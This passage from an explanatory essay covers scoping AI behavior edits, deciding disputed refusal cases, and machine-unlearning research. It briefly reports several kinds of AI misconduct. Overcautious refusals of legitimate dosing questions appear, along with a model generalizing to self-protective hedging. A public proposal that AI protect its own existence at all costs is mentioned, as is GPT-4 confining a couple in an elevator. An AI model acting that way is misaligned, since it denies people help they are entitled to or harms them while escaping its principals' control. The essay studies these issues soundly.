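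The company will eventually have this problem with its scope statement. Suppose that next year it connects the assistant to a bedside pill dispenser, and a user asks for "the usual". The assistant never states an amount. The statement's test question, "Could the reader work out the amount from this?", doesn't help, because the user can swallow the pills without knowing the amount. The company would have to look at why it wanted the edit.

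### Boundaries that look factual

Some people would say that this overstates the difficulty. Whether a conversation is in Spanish is a matter of fact, and so is whether a document is on a deletion list. Whether a dose is safe is also a matter of fact, so the company should look it up rather than settle it by majority vote.

This view is right about many cases, and the best evidence for it comes from drug doses. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected 230 consumer questions about ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen). Two people independently used the limits on the product labels to classify each proposed action as permitted, prohibited or ambiguous. They agreed on 222 of the 230 (96.5%). Taking 1,500 mg of paracetamol at once exceeds the single-dose limit, whatever anyone believes about personal freedom.

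But the two labelers could agree this well only because someone had already chosen the rules. The general daily maximum for acetaminophen is 4,000 mg, while the label on one extra-strength product sets a limit of 3,000 mg. Kousar and colleagues use the lower limit for that product, so their rules prohibit a daily total of 3,500 mg, which the general limit would allow. The "ambiguous" label also covers questions that need clinical judgment beyond the benchmark's scope, so the labelers didn't have to settle some of the harder questions.

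The same goes for "prescription-only". Australia has required a prescription for codeine since 2018, while British pharmacies sell some low-dose codeine products without one. The company can look up these rules, but someone has to choose which country's rules should apply to an Australian tourist in London. In easy cases, such as a question about Python, nobody will object to the choice.

### One score, two readings

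In October 2026 the Chinese AI lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model built for anyone to download, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. This raises the same question about boundaries as a behavior edit, although Moonshot filtered the data during training instead of changing a finished model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the unfiltered data and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

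*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the tasks as writing working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. If the goal of the removal was a model that can't do this, it fell severely short, because the model still succeeds on 81% of the tasks. The failure rate did double, from 9.5% to 19%, but that won't hinder an attacker much if they can try many targets.

On another reading, much of the 81% is legitimate skill that Moonshot was right to preserve. Defenders also find flaws and show that an attacker could exploit them, so they can decide what to fix first. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models help more organizations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Moonshot also kept general coding tasks in the training, and a model that is good at understanding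 code will probably be fairly good at breaking it.

Moonshot itself had a third goal, which was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, the score only has to stay below those of the best existing models, and Moonshot says it does. This goal takes account of what attackers can already get elsewhere, but it allows the model to become more dangerous each time the frontier advances.

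If Moonshot removed too little, that harms a hospital running unpatched software, and if it removed too much, that harms a volunteer who maintains an old open-source library and can't afford a security audit. Separate tests of attack and defense would show how much each stands to lose, but not whose loss should count for more.

### Finding the judgments before the edit

A company can find many of these judgments before it edits anything:

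1. Write some near cases, without labels.
2. Have several people label each one "change" or "leave alone" on their own, with a line explaining why.
3. List every case on which they disagree.
4. For each of those, write down whom it would hurt if the assistant declined, and whom it would hurt if the assistant answered.
5. Ask each person what they would have to learn to change their label.

People should label independently because those who have heard their manager's opinion tend to drift toward it. The results from Sap and colleagues also suggest choosing people who are likely to differ, since five people with the same beliefs may agree on everything and find no value judgments.

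For the company's edit, three of the disputed cases might look like this:

| Near case | Harm if the assistant declines | Harm if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks for the usual adult dose | A patient waits while the nurse looks elsewhere | Someone who lied about being a nurse gets the dose, or a patient gets a wrong one |
| A parent at 2 a.m. can't make sense of the label on a child's antibiotic | The child misses a dose, or the parent guesses | The child gets the wrong amount because the assistant misread the label |
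| Someone will take a friend's sleeping pills tonight whatever the assistant replies | That person guesses, perhaps fatally | That person trusts a wrong number, or others take the answer as permission |

The nurse's case seemed easy when the company wrote its scope statement, but other developers have decided differently. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool for low-resource clinics that refuses dosing questions even though its users are clinicians. Its developers give the example of a gentamicin dose for a 3 kg newborn, and they consider a wrong number there the most harmful thing the tool could produce. Part of the difference may be factual, because their tool runs on a small model and a larger one might get the dose wrong less often.

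Some arithmetic can separate the factual part of a disagreement from the rest. Let p be the chance that someone who claims to be a nurse isn't one. The scope classifier's threshold of 0.1 came from treating a dose given to a member of the public as nine times as bad as refusing a nurse. If it's w times as bad instead, declining is better when

p > 1/(1 + w)

Suppose two reviewers both think that p is 0.3. One sets w at 9, as before, and wants the assistant to decline. The other sets w at 1, which raises the threshold to 0.5, and wants it to answer. Checking who the users are will make them agree only if p turns out to be below 0.1 or above 0.5. But if both set w at 9, and one thinks p is 0.3 while the other thinks it's 0.05, they should check who the users are.

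In the parent's case, the reviewers may disagree about whether "ask a pharmacist" counts as help when the pharmacy is closed. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that revises the scoring rules used in training. One set of its rules for medical answers penalizes refusing a harmless medication question without offering next steps, and generic advice to consult a professional isn't enough on its own. Those rules also recommend checking the prescription label, which this parent has already tried. A reviewer who wants the assistant to explain the label might change their mind on learning that it often misreads photographs, but one who thinks the company should never be responsible for a child's dose probably wouldn't.

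The person who will take the pills anyway is the hardest of the three cases. *OR-Bench* (2024), an earlier over-refusal benchmark, calls refusal "a false binary", and the assistant can help without giving an amount by warning against mixing the pills with alcohol, describing the signs of an overdose, and saying when to call an ambulance. Most reviewers would probably accept that much. They may still disagree about giving the amount, which is what the person asked for and could matter most that night.

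Facts can narrow this disagreement. Even for over-the-counter drugs with printed limits, the eight models Kousar and colleagues tested approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of prohibited doses, which strengthens the case for declining. It would also help to know how many people who ask this question are thinking of harming themselves. But reviewers could agree on every number and still choose different labels, because one may think the company owes the most to the person asking, while another worries more about everyone who might read the answer as permission. The case therefore goes into the scope statement as undecided, along with both lists of people it could hurt.

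## Who should settle disputed cases

The company now has a list of cases on which its reviewers disagree. It can't leave them undecided forever, because once the edit ships, the assistant will respond in some way when a nurse asks for a dose. Five parties have a reasonable claim to decide how it should respond: the developer, whoever asked for the change, the people the change affects, a panel drawn from the public, and the model itself.

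Suppose a company trained the model behind its assistant and also sells access to the model. One customer, a hospital, uses it in a tool for its wards. Another, a pharmacy chain, offers it to anyone who visits its website. Someone who says they are a nurse asks for the usual adult dose of a prescription antibiotic.

### The developer

The developer can change the model, hears complaints from every customer, and will probably get the blame if someone dies. If it publishes its rules, outsiders can check the model's behavior against them.

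OpenAI publishes a document of this kind, the Model Spec. It released the current version in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, a post that stresses good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, the businesses that build on its models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

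An earlier version of the Spec shows how such a division can work. OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. The next levels are, in order, the instructions of the business that built the application, the user's instructions, and guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Lower-level instructions settle whatever the root rules leave open. The overview mentions wrong medication doses as an example of a mistake in carrying out a task, which suggests that OpenAI saw giving doses as a task to do correctly rather than one to refuse. On that reading, the assistant would answer the nurse unless the hospital or the pharmacy chain has told it not to.

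A published specification is usually clearest about cases that nobody disputes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't help anyone learn what to do in difficult cases. A nurse logged in to a hospital's own tool would be such an example, since everything about the situation favors answering. A reader would learn much more from an example in which someone on the pharmacy's website at three in the morning says they're a nurse.

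A developer can add hard cases as they come up. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and some changes in the first came from public input. But the developer still chooses which criticisms to act on, and it has its own interests. The 2025 Spec names protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. News outlets would report a fatal dose but not a nurse who had to look elsewhere for dosing information, so a developer deciding alone will tend to make its model refuse too much.

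### Whoever asked for the change

The hospital knows things about its users that the developer doesn't. Its tool requires a staff login, so the chance that a "nurse" isn't a clinician might be 1%. On the pharmacy chain's website, where anyone can type "I'm a nurse", it might be 30%. If both customers use the earlier threshold of 10%, the hospital should answer and the pharmacy chain should decline, even though they have the same values. If the developer makes one rule for both, it will be wrong for one of them.

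Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accepts a version of this argument. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from Claude, asks the model to respect a business customer's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them.

But the people who ask for a change often don't suffer its bad effects. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI defends giving its business customers broad latitude, arguing that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That may be true of a pharmacy chain, whose visitors can go to another website. But the nurse can't switch to other software mid-shift, and the patient had no part in buying it.

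The usual reply is to let customers decide, as long as they meet a minimum standard that the developer sets. OpenAI's 2025 minimum was lower for business customers than for its own products. OpenAI committed to giving ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only encouraged businesses that build on its models to do the same.

Letting customers decide also limits how the company can make the edit. If it trains the model to refuse nurses, it has decided for both the hospital and the pharmacy chain, and the hospital may not be able to undo the refusal with an instruction. To leave the decision to its customers, the company has to keep nurses out of the edit and let each customer turn the refusal on separately.

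### The people affected, through the law

The law can give a say to people who are neither customers nor users. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people require an organization to erase data about them, for instance when it no longer needs the data for its original purpose or when they withdraw their consent. The article has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and information, public health, and legal claims.

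The best-known erasure case is older than the GDPR. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed two notices about an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security contributions. The notices still came up in 2010 when people searched for his name on Google. He complained to the Spanish data protection agency, which ordered Google to remove the links but let the newspaper keep its pages. In its *Google Spain* judgment of 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google could have to remove links from the results of a search for a person's name, even if the newspaper had published the page lawfully. The court thought that the person's rights would generally outweigh both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page that way. The public's interest could prevail if, for example, the person played a role in public life.

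This is a surprisingly good scope statement. The change applies to searches for the person's name, but not to the newspaper's own page or to other searches that lead there. The court also explained why it treated a similar case, that of a public figure, differently. In 2019 it settled another question of scope, holding that EU law doesn't require Google to remove links from every version of its search engine worldwide.

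Still, four years passed between the complaint and the judgment, and a developer may replace its model several times in that time. Courts also see very few of the disputes, because Google makes the first decision on each request and most people who disagree with it will never go to court. Defenders of the legal route can answer that courts don't need to see every dispute, because one judgment with reasons guides thousands of later decisions, and the possibility of an appeal makes the first decision-maker more careful.

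Courts and regulators are still working out when a person has any legal claim involving an AI model. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that developers can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Regulators have to examine each case, and in a serious one they could order a developer to erase the model. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the photographs used in its training. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. The two cases involved different models, evidence and laws, so the rulings don't directly contradict each other, but neither settles how far a removal should reach. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether a model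 that must stop reproducing a song may produce a close paraphrase of it.

None of this helps the nurse much. The usual dose of an antibiotic isn't personal data, and nurses have no general legal right to an answer from a chatbot. But EU law requires the leaflet in the box to state the dose, which weakens the case for keeping the dose secret. A patient who takes a wrong dose may be able to sue someone, but a later lawsuit is a poor way to decide what the assistant should do when the nurse asks.

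### A panel

In a 2022 paper, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed one way to use a panel, called jury learning. Most classifiers learn from the labels that a majority of annotators chose, so annotators who disagree with the majority have no effect on the result. Jury learning trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a new item. A developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people of whom half are women and a third are Black. The system draws annotators who fit that description, predicts each one's label, and combines the predictions into a verdict. When content moderators chose juries for judging toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

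That figure shows how much depends on the composition of the jury. Suppose that 80% of nurses and 30% of other people think the assistant should answer the nurse on the pharmacy's website. A jury of six nurses and six others will contain 6.6 votes for answering on average, which is just over half. With two nurses and ten others, the average is 4.6. Whoever picks the jurors can therefore pick the verdict. The reply is that an ordinary dataset has a jury too, consisting of whoever happened to label it, and with jury learning people can at least see the composition and argue about it. (The jurors never meet, however, or even see the case. The system predicts their votes from what they said about other items, so nobody can change their mind after hearing from a pharmacist.)

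In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public for rules instead of labels. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes the design. About 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. The organizers kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the groups of like-minded voters that Polis identified, and rewrote them as training instructions of the form "choose the response that is more X".

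In a 2024 paper, Saffron Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written. The models did about equally well on tests of language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively where the other model refused.

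He and colleagues are more critical. Participants proposed that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, but also that developers shouldn't train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Someone proposed that the AI must protect its own existence at all costs. The organizers filtered out many of the conflicts, but the principle that the AI should be "as helpful to the user as possible" remained, and it often conflicts with the safety rules.

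The two principles also clash in the nurse's case, where being as helpful as possible means giving the dose and being careful may mean declining. A thousand people could endorse both principles without addressing that case. For a dispute about scope, the company would learn more by giving a smaller panel the two lists of people each decision could hurt and asking it to discuss the actual cases.

### The model

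The model is the only candidate present in every conversation. It can take into account that a user who claims to be a nurse has spent the past half hour discussing a ward rota, or has just asked how many tablets it would take to pass out.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer giving Claude good judgment and explaining the reasons for any rules. One reason is that, as Anthropic currently understands it, training Claude on even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. In their example, Claude is taught to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. Claude might then generalize and see itself as "the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs.

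That rule is worryingly similar to the company's edit, which sends people to a pharmacist or doctor. If the company trains the assistant to send nurses there too, without giving a reason in the training data, the assistant may learn something about what kind of assistant it is and start hedging on questions unrelated to drugs. The constitution presents this as a belief rather than an experimental result, although experiments on narrow fine-tuning make it plausible. In any case, the company can easily state the edit's purpose in the training examples and include some conversations in which that purpose is a reason to answer.

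The main objection to leaving decisions to the model is that nobody can be sure in advance what it will decide. He et al. put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator, under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. After hearing about a deadly virus and a lockdown, it shut a couple in the elevator to protect them. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them in would do more harm than good. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4, but people can still lie to it, for example by making up a ward rota once they learn that the assistant trusts nurses.

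Askell and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that clear rules make more sense when errors would do serious harm, when a model's judgment may not be robust enough, or when people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. Questions about doses on a public website meet at least two of those conditions. The assistant could reasonably use its judgment about the nurse's question on the hospital's tool, where the login establishes who is asking, but it probably needs a rule on the pharmacy's website.

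### Whoever applies the decision

A further problem with all five candidates is that somebody else usually applies their decision. Suppose the company writes that the edit "does not apply to clinicians". An annotator or model labeling training examples then has to decide whether "clinician" includes a nursing student, or a care worker who hands out pills in a retirement home.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much freedom annotators have when they use a list of principles to choose between two replies. The principles are in consensus if at least one favors one reply and none favors the other. They conflict if some favor each reply, as when "be helpful" favors "take an aspirin" and "refer to experts" favors "see a doctor". They are indifferent if none favors either reply. Unless the principles are in consensus, the annotator decides.

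In one study, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which of two replies each of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI favored. The pairs came from two public datasets in which people had chosen the better reply. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. When the principles agreed, the human annotators still chose the other reply 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

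Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The annotators of Anthropic's dataset had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had told them largely to follow their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what some of the principles favored. When the researchers tested it as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows that its judgments are consistent. The figures better support the more modest claim that a list of sensible principles is a poor guide to what a model will learn from people who never read it.

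A model may not learn the annotators' priorities either. Buyl and colleagues worked out how annotators ranked conflicting principles, then measured the share of pairs that a model ranked in the opposite order. On Anthropic's dataset, the share was 14.3% and 20.5% for two reward models, which score replies during training. For the two language models trained with those scores, it was 71.2% and 43.9%, slightly higher than before the training. These were small models. Among larger ones, the share was 35.1% for GPT-4o, 36.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

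He et al. took 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five language models whether the replies in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply should indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, such disagreement occurred in more than 85%. The models also tended to read rules broadly, though this varied from rule to rule. If that tendency carries over to scope statements, a model that labels the company's training data will extend both the refusal and its exceptions further than the company intended.

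Better wording helps. He and colleagues had one model apply each of five rules in twelve ways, adapted from the principles that judges use to interpret statutes, and measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of the twelve readings that lead to the judgment y. D is 0 if all twelve agree and 1 if they split six to six. D averaged 0.413 for the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity", about the same as for an eleven-to-one split. After a program reworded the rule as "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", it averaged 0.033.

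However, agreement is only useful if people agree on what the author meant, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee this. One of their rules changed from requiring replies to "respect" everyone's privacy to requiring them not to "infringe upon" it. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the second arguably requires less, and it's easier to agree that a reply has met a lower standard. The company could get perfect agreement about nurses by replacing "clinicians" with "users who have logged in with a hospital account", but this would exclude every nurse who works somewhere else.

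### Matching disputes to deciders

The company doesn't have to choose one decider for everything. It can ask, for each dispute, who knows the facts that matter and who will bear the cost of a mistake:

| Dispute | Who should decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| May staff on the hospital's wards get doses? | The hospital | It knows who has logged in and is responsible for the patients |
| May a self-described nurse on a public website get them? | The developer, in a published rule | People will lie, so the answer has to be predictable |
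| Should the assistant forget a named person's old debts? | The law, after a first decision by the developer | The person may never use the assistant, and needs someone to appeal to |
| Should it give an amount to someone who will take a friend's pills anyway? | A panel advises and the developer decides | The facts don't settle it, and someone has to answer for the result |
| Does "the usual" count as asking for an amount? | The model, which flags the case for review | Nobody anticipated it, and the user is waiting |

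Some people will object that the developer still appears too often in the table. That's hard to avoid while the developer controls the training, but the table at least limits what the developer can do alone. For instance, if it overrules the panel about the friend's pills, it should have to publish its reasons.

### Deciding before the results come in

Whoever decides, the company should record the decision before anyone sees how the edited model behaves. Otherwise it can improve the results by counting whatever the model did as correct.

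Suppose the company tests an edit on 200 questions. It wants the assistant to start declining 100 of them and to keep answering the other 100, of which 40 come from nurses. The edited assistant declines 95 of the first 100. It also declines 38 of the nurses' questions and 2 of the remaining 60, so it overreaches on 40 out of 100. After seeing these results, a manager says the assistant probably shouldn't give doses to people who only claim to be nurses. If the company then moves those 40 questions inside the scope, the same model declines 133 of the 140 questions it should, which is still 95%. It now overreaches on only 2 out of 60, or about 3%.

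The manager may be right about nurses, but nobody can tell whether the argument or the 40% persuaded them. Medical journals had a similar problem with trials whose authors chose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the data, and since 2005 many have refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance. The company can still change its mind, as long as it dates the new decision, keeps the old one, and reports the results under both.

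A useful record also includes the reasons. He et al. point out that legislatures leave documents that help courts interpret an unclear statute, while the people who write constitutions for AI leave no comparable record. For the nurse, an entry might read: "Decline if a user on the public website claims to be a nurse but there is no login. The head of clinical safety decided this because we expect about three in ten such claims to be false. Two reviewers disagreed because the dose is printed on the leaflet. Reopen the case if fewer than one in ten claims turn out to be false." This would help someone who later has to decide about a nursing student much more than the word "decline" alone.

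### Contesting a decision

A nurse can object to a refusal only if they can tell it is one. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a passage that lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining but asks it to be open about not helping, instead of quietly giving a worse answer. This is a good minimum, but the nurse also needs to know whose decision it was. OpenAI's 2025 Spec notes that users may not know what instructions a business has given the model. A nurse on the pharmacy's website may therefore blame the developer for the pharmacy's choice, or the pharmacy for the developer's.

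The GDPR offers a reasonable template. An organization normally has one month to respond to a request for erasure, and if it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person where to complain. The company could do the same for disputes about scope. When the assistant refuses a request, it would mention that the refusal is a policy and link to a complaint form. Someone who didn't make the original decision would review the complaint against the recorded reasons. If the nurse wins, the company would change the scope statement and test the edit again, so that other nurses don't have to make the same complaint.

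Complaints, though, will come mostly from people the assistant refused to answer. A nurse who doesn't get an answer knows it immediately and may be annoyed enough to complain. If the assistant gives a dose to someone who lied about being a nurse, that person won't complain, and a patient who receives the wrong amount may never learn where the number came from. A company that only listens to complaints will therefore keep loosening its edit. To learn when the assistant gave a dose it shouldn't have, the company has to have clinicians review a random sample of the conversations in which it gave one, and give hospitals and poison centers a way to report harm, whether or not they or the patients are customers.

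## How much unlearning removes beyond the listed examples

Suppose the company decides to fix its assistant by unlearning, and an engineer loads the twelve transcripts as the forget set. The engineer first needs to know what would count as a perfect result. Researchers usually define one with a reference model, the model that would exist if the developer had trained on different data. Depending on which reference model is chosen, the same twelve transcripts can require a huge edit or no edit at all.

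### Two reference models

The training procedure A, applied to the training data D, produces the finished model A(D). The forget set S is part of D. For data deletion, the reference is A(D \ S), the model that training would have produced from everything except S. Retraining from scratch produces exactly this model but takes a lot of computation, so an unlearning method U starts from A(D) and is designed to reach the same result with less.

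Training involves some chance, such as the order of the examples, so A(D \ S) is really a range of possible models, some likelier than others. The formal standard that Triantafillou and colleagues use comes from privacy research. For every set R of possible models, it requires

Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two procedures swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

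For concept removal, Triantafillou and colleagues change the reference from A(D \ S) to A(D \ S_full), where S_full contains every example in D that shows the behavior. The developer still supplies only S, so the method has to generalize from S to the rest of S_full.

How far apart the two references are depends on how much the model memorized. The memorization score of a training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, is

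mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on D without i]

where f is the trained model. Take a photo of a cat that somebody mislabeled "chair". If the photo is in the training data, perhaps 98% of training runs give a model that calls it a chair, and if it isn't, perhaps 1% do. The score is 0.97. For an ordinary, correctly labeled cat photo, the two figures might be 99% and 98%, because thousands of other cat photos teach the model the same thing. Cross-influence is the same subtraction for a different example j: how much does training on i change the model's chance of getting j right?

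Together, the two scores predict what deletion will do. Deleting the mislabeled photo makes the model stop calling that cat a chair, and probably affects little else. If an example also has high cross-influence, deleting it harms the model's answers on other examples too. If both scores are low, as with the ordinary cat photo, deletion changes nothing, so leaving the model unchanged counts as perfect data deletion. If the same photo were used to request concept removal, the result would have to be a model that had never seen a cat.

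The twelve transcripts are an extreme case, because they probably aren't in the training data at all. They are conversations that the finished assistant had with customers. Taking them out of D leaves D as it was, so the company could achieve perfect data deletion by doing nothing. (Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this happens with language models, and suggest broadening their definition of concept removal to allow for it.)

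Concept removal comes closer to what the company wants, but it still doesn't produce the assistant in the scope statement, which has learned the doses and declines to tell certain people. If S_full is every training text that states a dose of a prescription drug, the reference model was not trained on package leaflets and can't answer the nurse. If S_full is only the conversations in which an assistant gives a dose to a member of the public, the reference model still learns the doses from leaflets. It also learns to answer questions helpfully, so it would probably give the doses to the public.

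### Two proposals for one word

Yoon and colleagues, who regard goals like the company's as matters of policy, reserve "machine unlearning" for data deletion with a precisely specified forget set. For other goals, including the bomb-making and Stephen King cases, they prefer words like suppression, editing and alignment. Triantafillou and colleagues would instead call data deletion "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for concept removal. If both proposals caught on, "unlearning" would mean different things in different papers.

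The two papers agree more than this suggests. Both judge data deletion by comparing the result with a model retrained without the data, and both criticize researchers for using tests designed for one goal to judge another. One common test, a membership inference attack, predicts whether a given example was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model can pass this test on every listed example and still retain knowledge of the rest of the topic. Yoon and colleagues object to tests that give a model credit for wrong answers about the forget set, since a retrained model would often get some of those questions right.

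Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's math solutions without permission, and this raised the model's score on a math test from 60% to 75%. Deleting the data should bring the score back to 60%, even if none of the test problems appear in the solutions. If the model still scores 75%, it is benefiting from the data, and if it scores 20%, it has also lost ability it would have had without the data. Training the model to refuse the original problems could leave the score at 75%.

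The papers mainly disagree about whether concept removal has a factual target. Triantafillou and colleagues think the target is A(D \ S_full), the model trained without the examples in S_full. Yoon and colleagues think such goals depend on choices about scope that the training data can't determine. But Triantafillou and colleagues concede that a partial forget set doesn't determine the behavior, so someone has to make a policy choice about which examples belong in S_full. After that, how a model trained without those examples would behave is a matter of fact, even if training one to find out is impractical.

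Triantafillou and colleagues also limit their definition to behaviors that come from an identifiable part of the training data, which excludes general abilities such as detecting edges in images. The company's goal seems to fall outside the definition too, and "policy" is a better label for it, because removing training examples would not teach the assistant to send people to a pharmacist.

Because developers are unlikely to retrain a frontier model to check an edit, Yoon and colleagues let them use a substitute for the reference model, as long as they say what it is. The substitute could be the last version saved before the data was added, a rerun of only the training stage that used the data, or a smaller model trained with and without the data.

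### When the forget set is incomplete

Confusing the two goals causes practical problems. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Goel and colleagues, who tried to remove the effects of corrupted training data. Methods built for data deletion could work when the forget set contained all the corrupted examples, but they failed badly when it contained only some of them.

If a hospital finds and deletes 300 of 1,000 mislabeled scans, the model still learns the same mistake from the other 700, even if it is retrained from scratch. The unlearning methods approximate a model trained without the 300 scans, A(D \ S), but the hospital needs one trained without all 1,000, A(D \ S_full).

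Gradient ascent, which reverses training updates on the forget set, makes a particular reply less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, the lost probability moves to other replies, and may well go to a paraphrase. An assistant that has unlearned "take two tablets" may then tell people that the usual amount is two.

### The same edit after a different history

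Whether unlearning one wording of a reply also removes another can depend on the order of the model's earlier training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) wrote a refusal and two differently worded compliant replies for each of 40 unsafe prompts. They trained copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the three kinds of reply in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant wordings.

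After four of the six orders, forgetting was shallow, meaning that the model became less likely to give the targeted wording but not the other one. After the other two, it was deep, and both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. The forget set, method and data were the same in all six cases. The experiment used only one small model and 40 prompts, so the four-to-two split isn't a reliable general rate, but it does show that a forget set and a method together don't determine the scope of an edit.

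In a larger experiment, Yu and colleagues trained five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages that covered following instructions, facts about fictional authors, math, and refusing unsafe requests. They changed only the position of the refusal stage, then had each model unlearn the refusals. The other three stages always came in the same order, so the reference model was the same wherever the refusal stage came.

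The results differed anyway. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when the refusals came first in training and by 2.9 when they came last. Forgetting was slowest when it came right after learning in nearly every combination of model and method. The order of training also changed the effect on math accuracy by more than 20 percentage points for two of the models.

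Yu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. Their proof uses the fact that gradient ascent pushes a prediction away from its label, and pushes harder as the error grows. Suppose two models predict 1.1 and 1.2 where the label is 1, and each step increases the error by 10%. After 50 steps the errors are about 11.7 and 23.5. The gap between the models has grown from 0.1 to about 11.7, so they can't both be close to the same reference.

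The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone. A method that also trains on retained data might make the two models behave similarly again, at least on inputs that resemble that data.

### Losses close to the forget set

Shallow forgetting is underreach. Unlearning also overreaches, and the damage tends to collect in one place. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out where for the simplest case, in which a developer uses gradient ascent to remove a single example x_f from a linear regression. For a retained example x_q, the expected squared error exceeds that of a retrained model by approximately

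c · σ² · ⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

Here ⟨x_q, x_f⟩ measures the overlap between the two examples' features, σ² is the noise in the data, and c depends on the forgotten example and on the number and size of the steps. Halving the overlap reduces the damage to a quarter, and an example with no overlap has almost no damage.

They then tested an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures in 100 classes, by deleting half of the training pictures of couches. A model retrained without those pictures still recognized 47.4% of them, because it had learned what couches look like from the remaining ones. The correct result of unlearning was therefore 47.4% accuracy on the deleted pictures, and a method that reduced it to zero would have removed too much.

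Gradient ascent lowered accuracy slightly more on the couches it was supposed to keep than on the ones it was supposed to forget. Accuracy was 66.6% on the kept couches, 33.1 points below the retrained model, and 68.6% on the couches to be forgotten. Accuracy on all the retained pictures was still 98.6%, only 1.3 points below the retrained model, because the kept couches make up about half a percent of those pictures. Another method, influence unlearning, lost 0.3 points on all the retained pictures and 25.0 on the kept couches.

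Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. Their classifier sorted CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad groups, and they made it forget aquarium fish, one of five classes in the "fish" group. With a method called DELETE, test accuracy fell from 90.0% to 0.7% on aquarium fish and from 80.0% to 2.8% on the other four kinds of fish, but only from 85.3% to 82.1% on the 95 classes outside the group. The loss on the other fish is hard to avoid in this task because the model had learned to give all five classes the same answer, "fish".

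They also trained a text classifier on data that labeled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then tried to unlearn those labels. One method, SalUn, cut the share of toxic sentences that the classifier labeled normal from 78.1% to 12.4%. But the share of harmless sentences about LGBTQ people that it labeled correctly also fell, from 95.5% to 57.6%. A forum that used this classifier as a filter would block about four in ten harmless posts about LGBTQ people.

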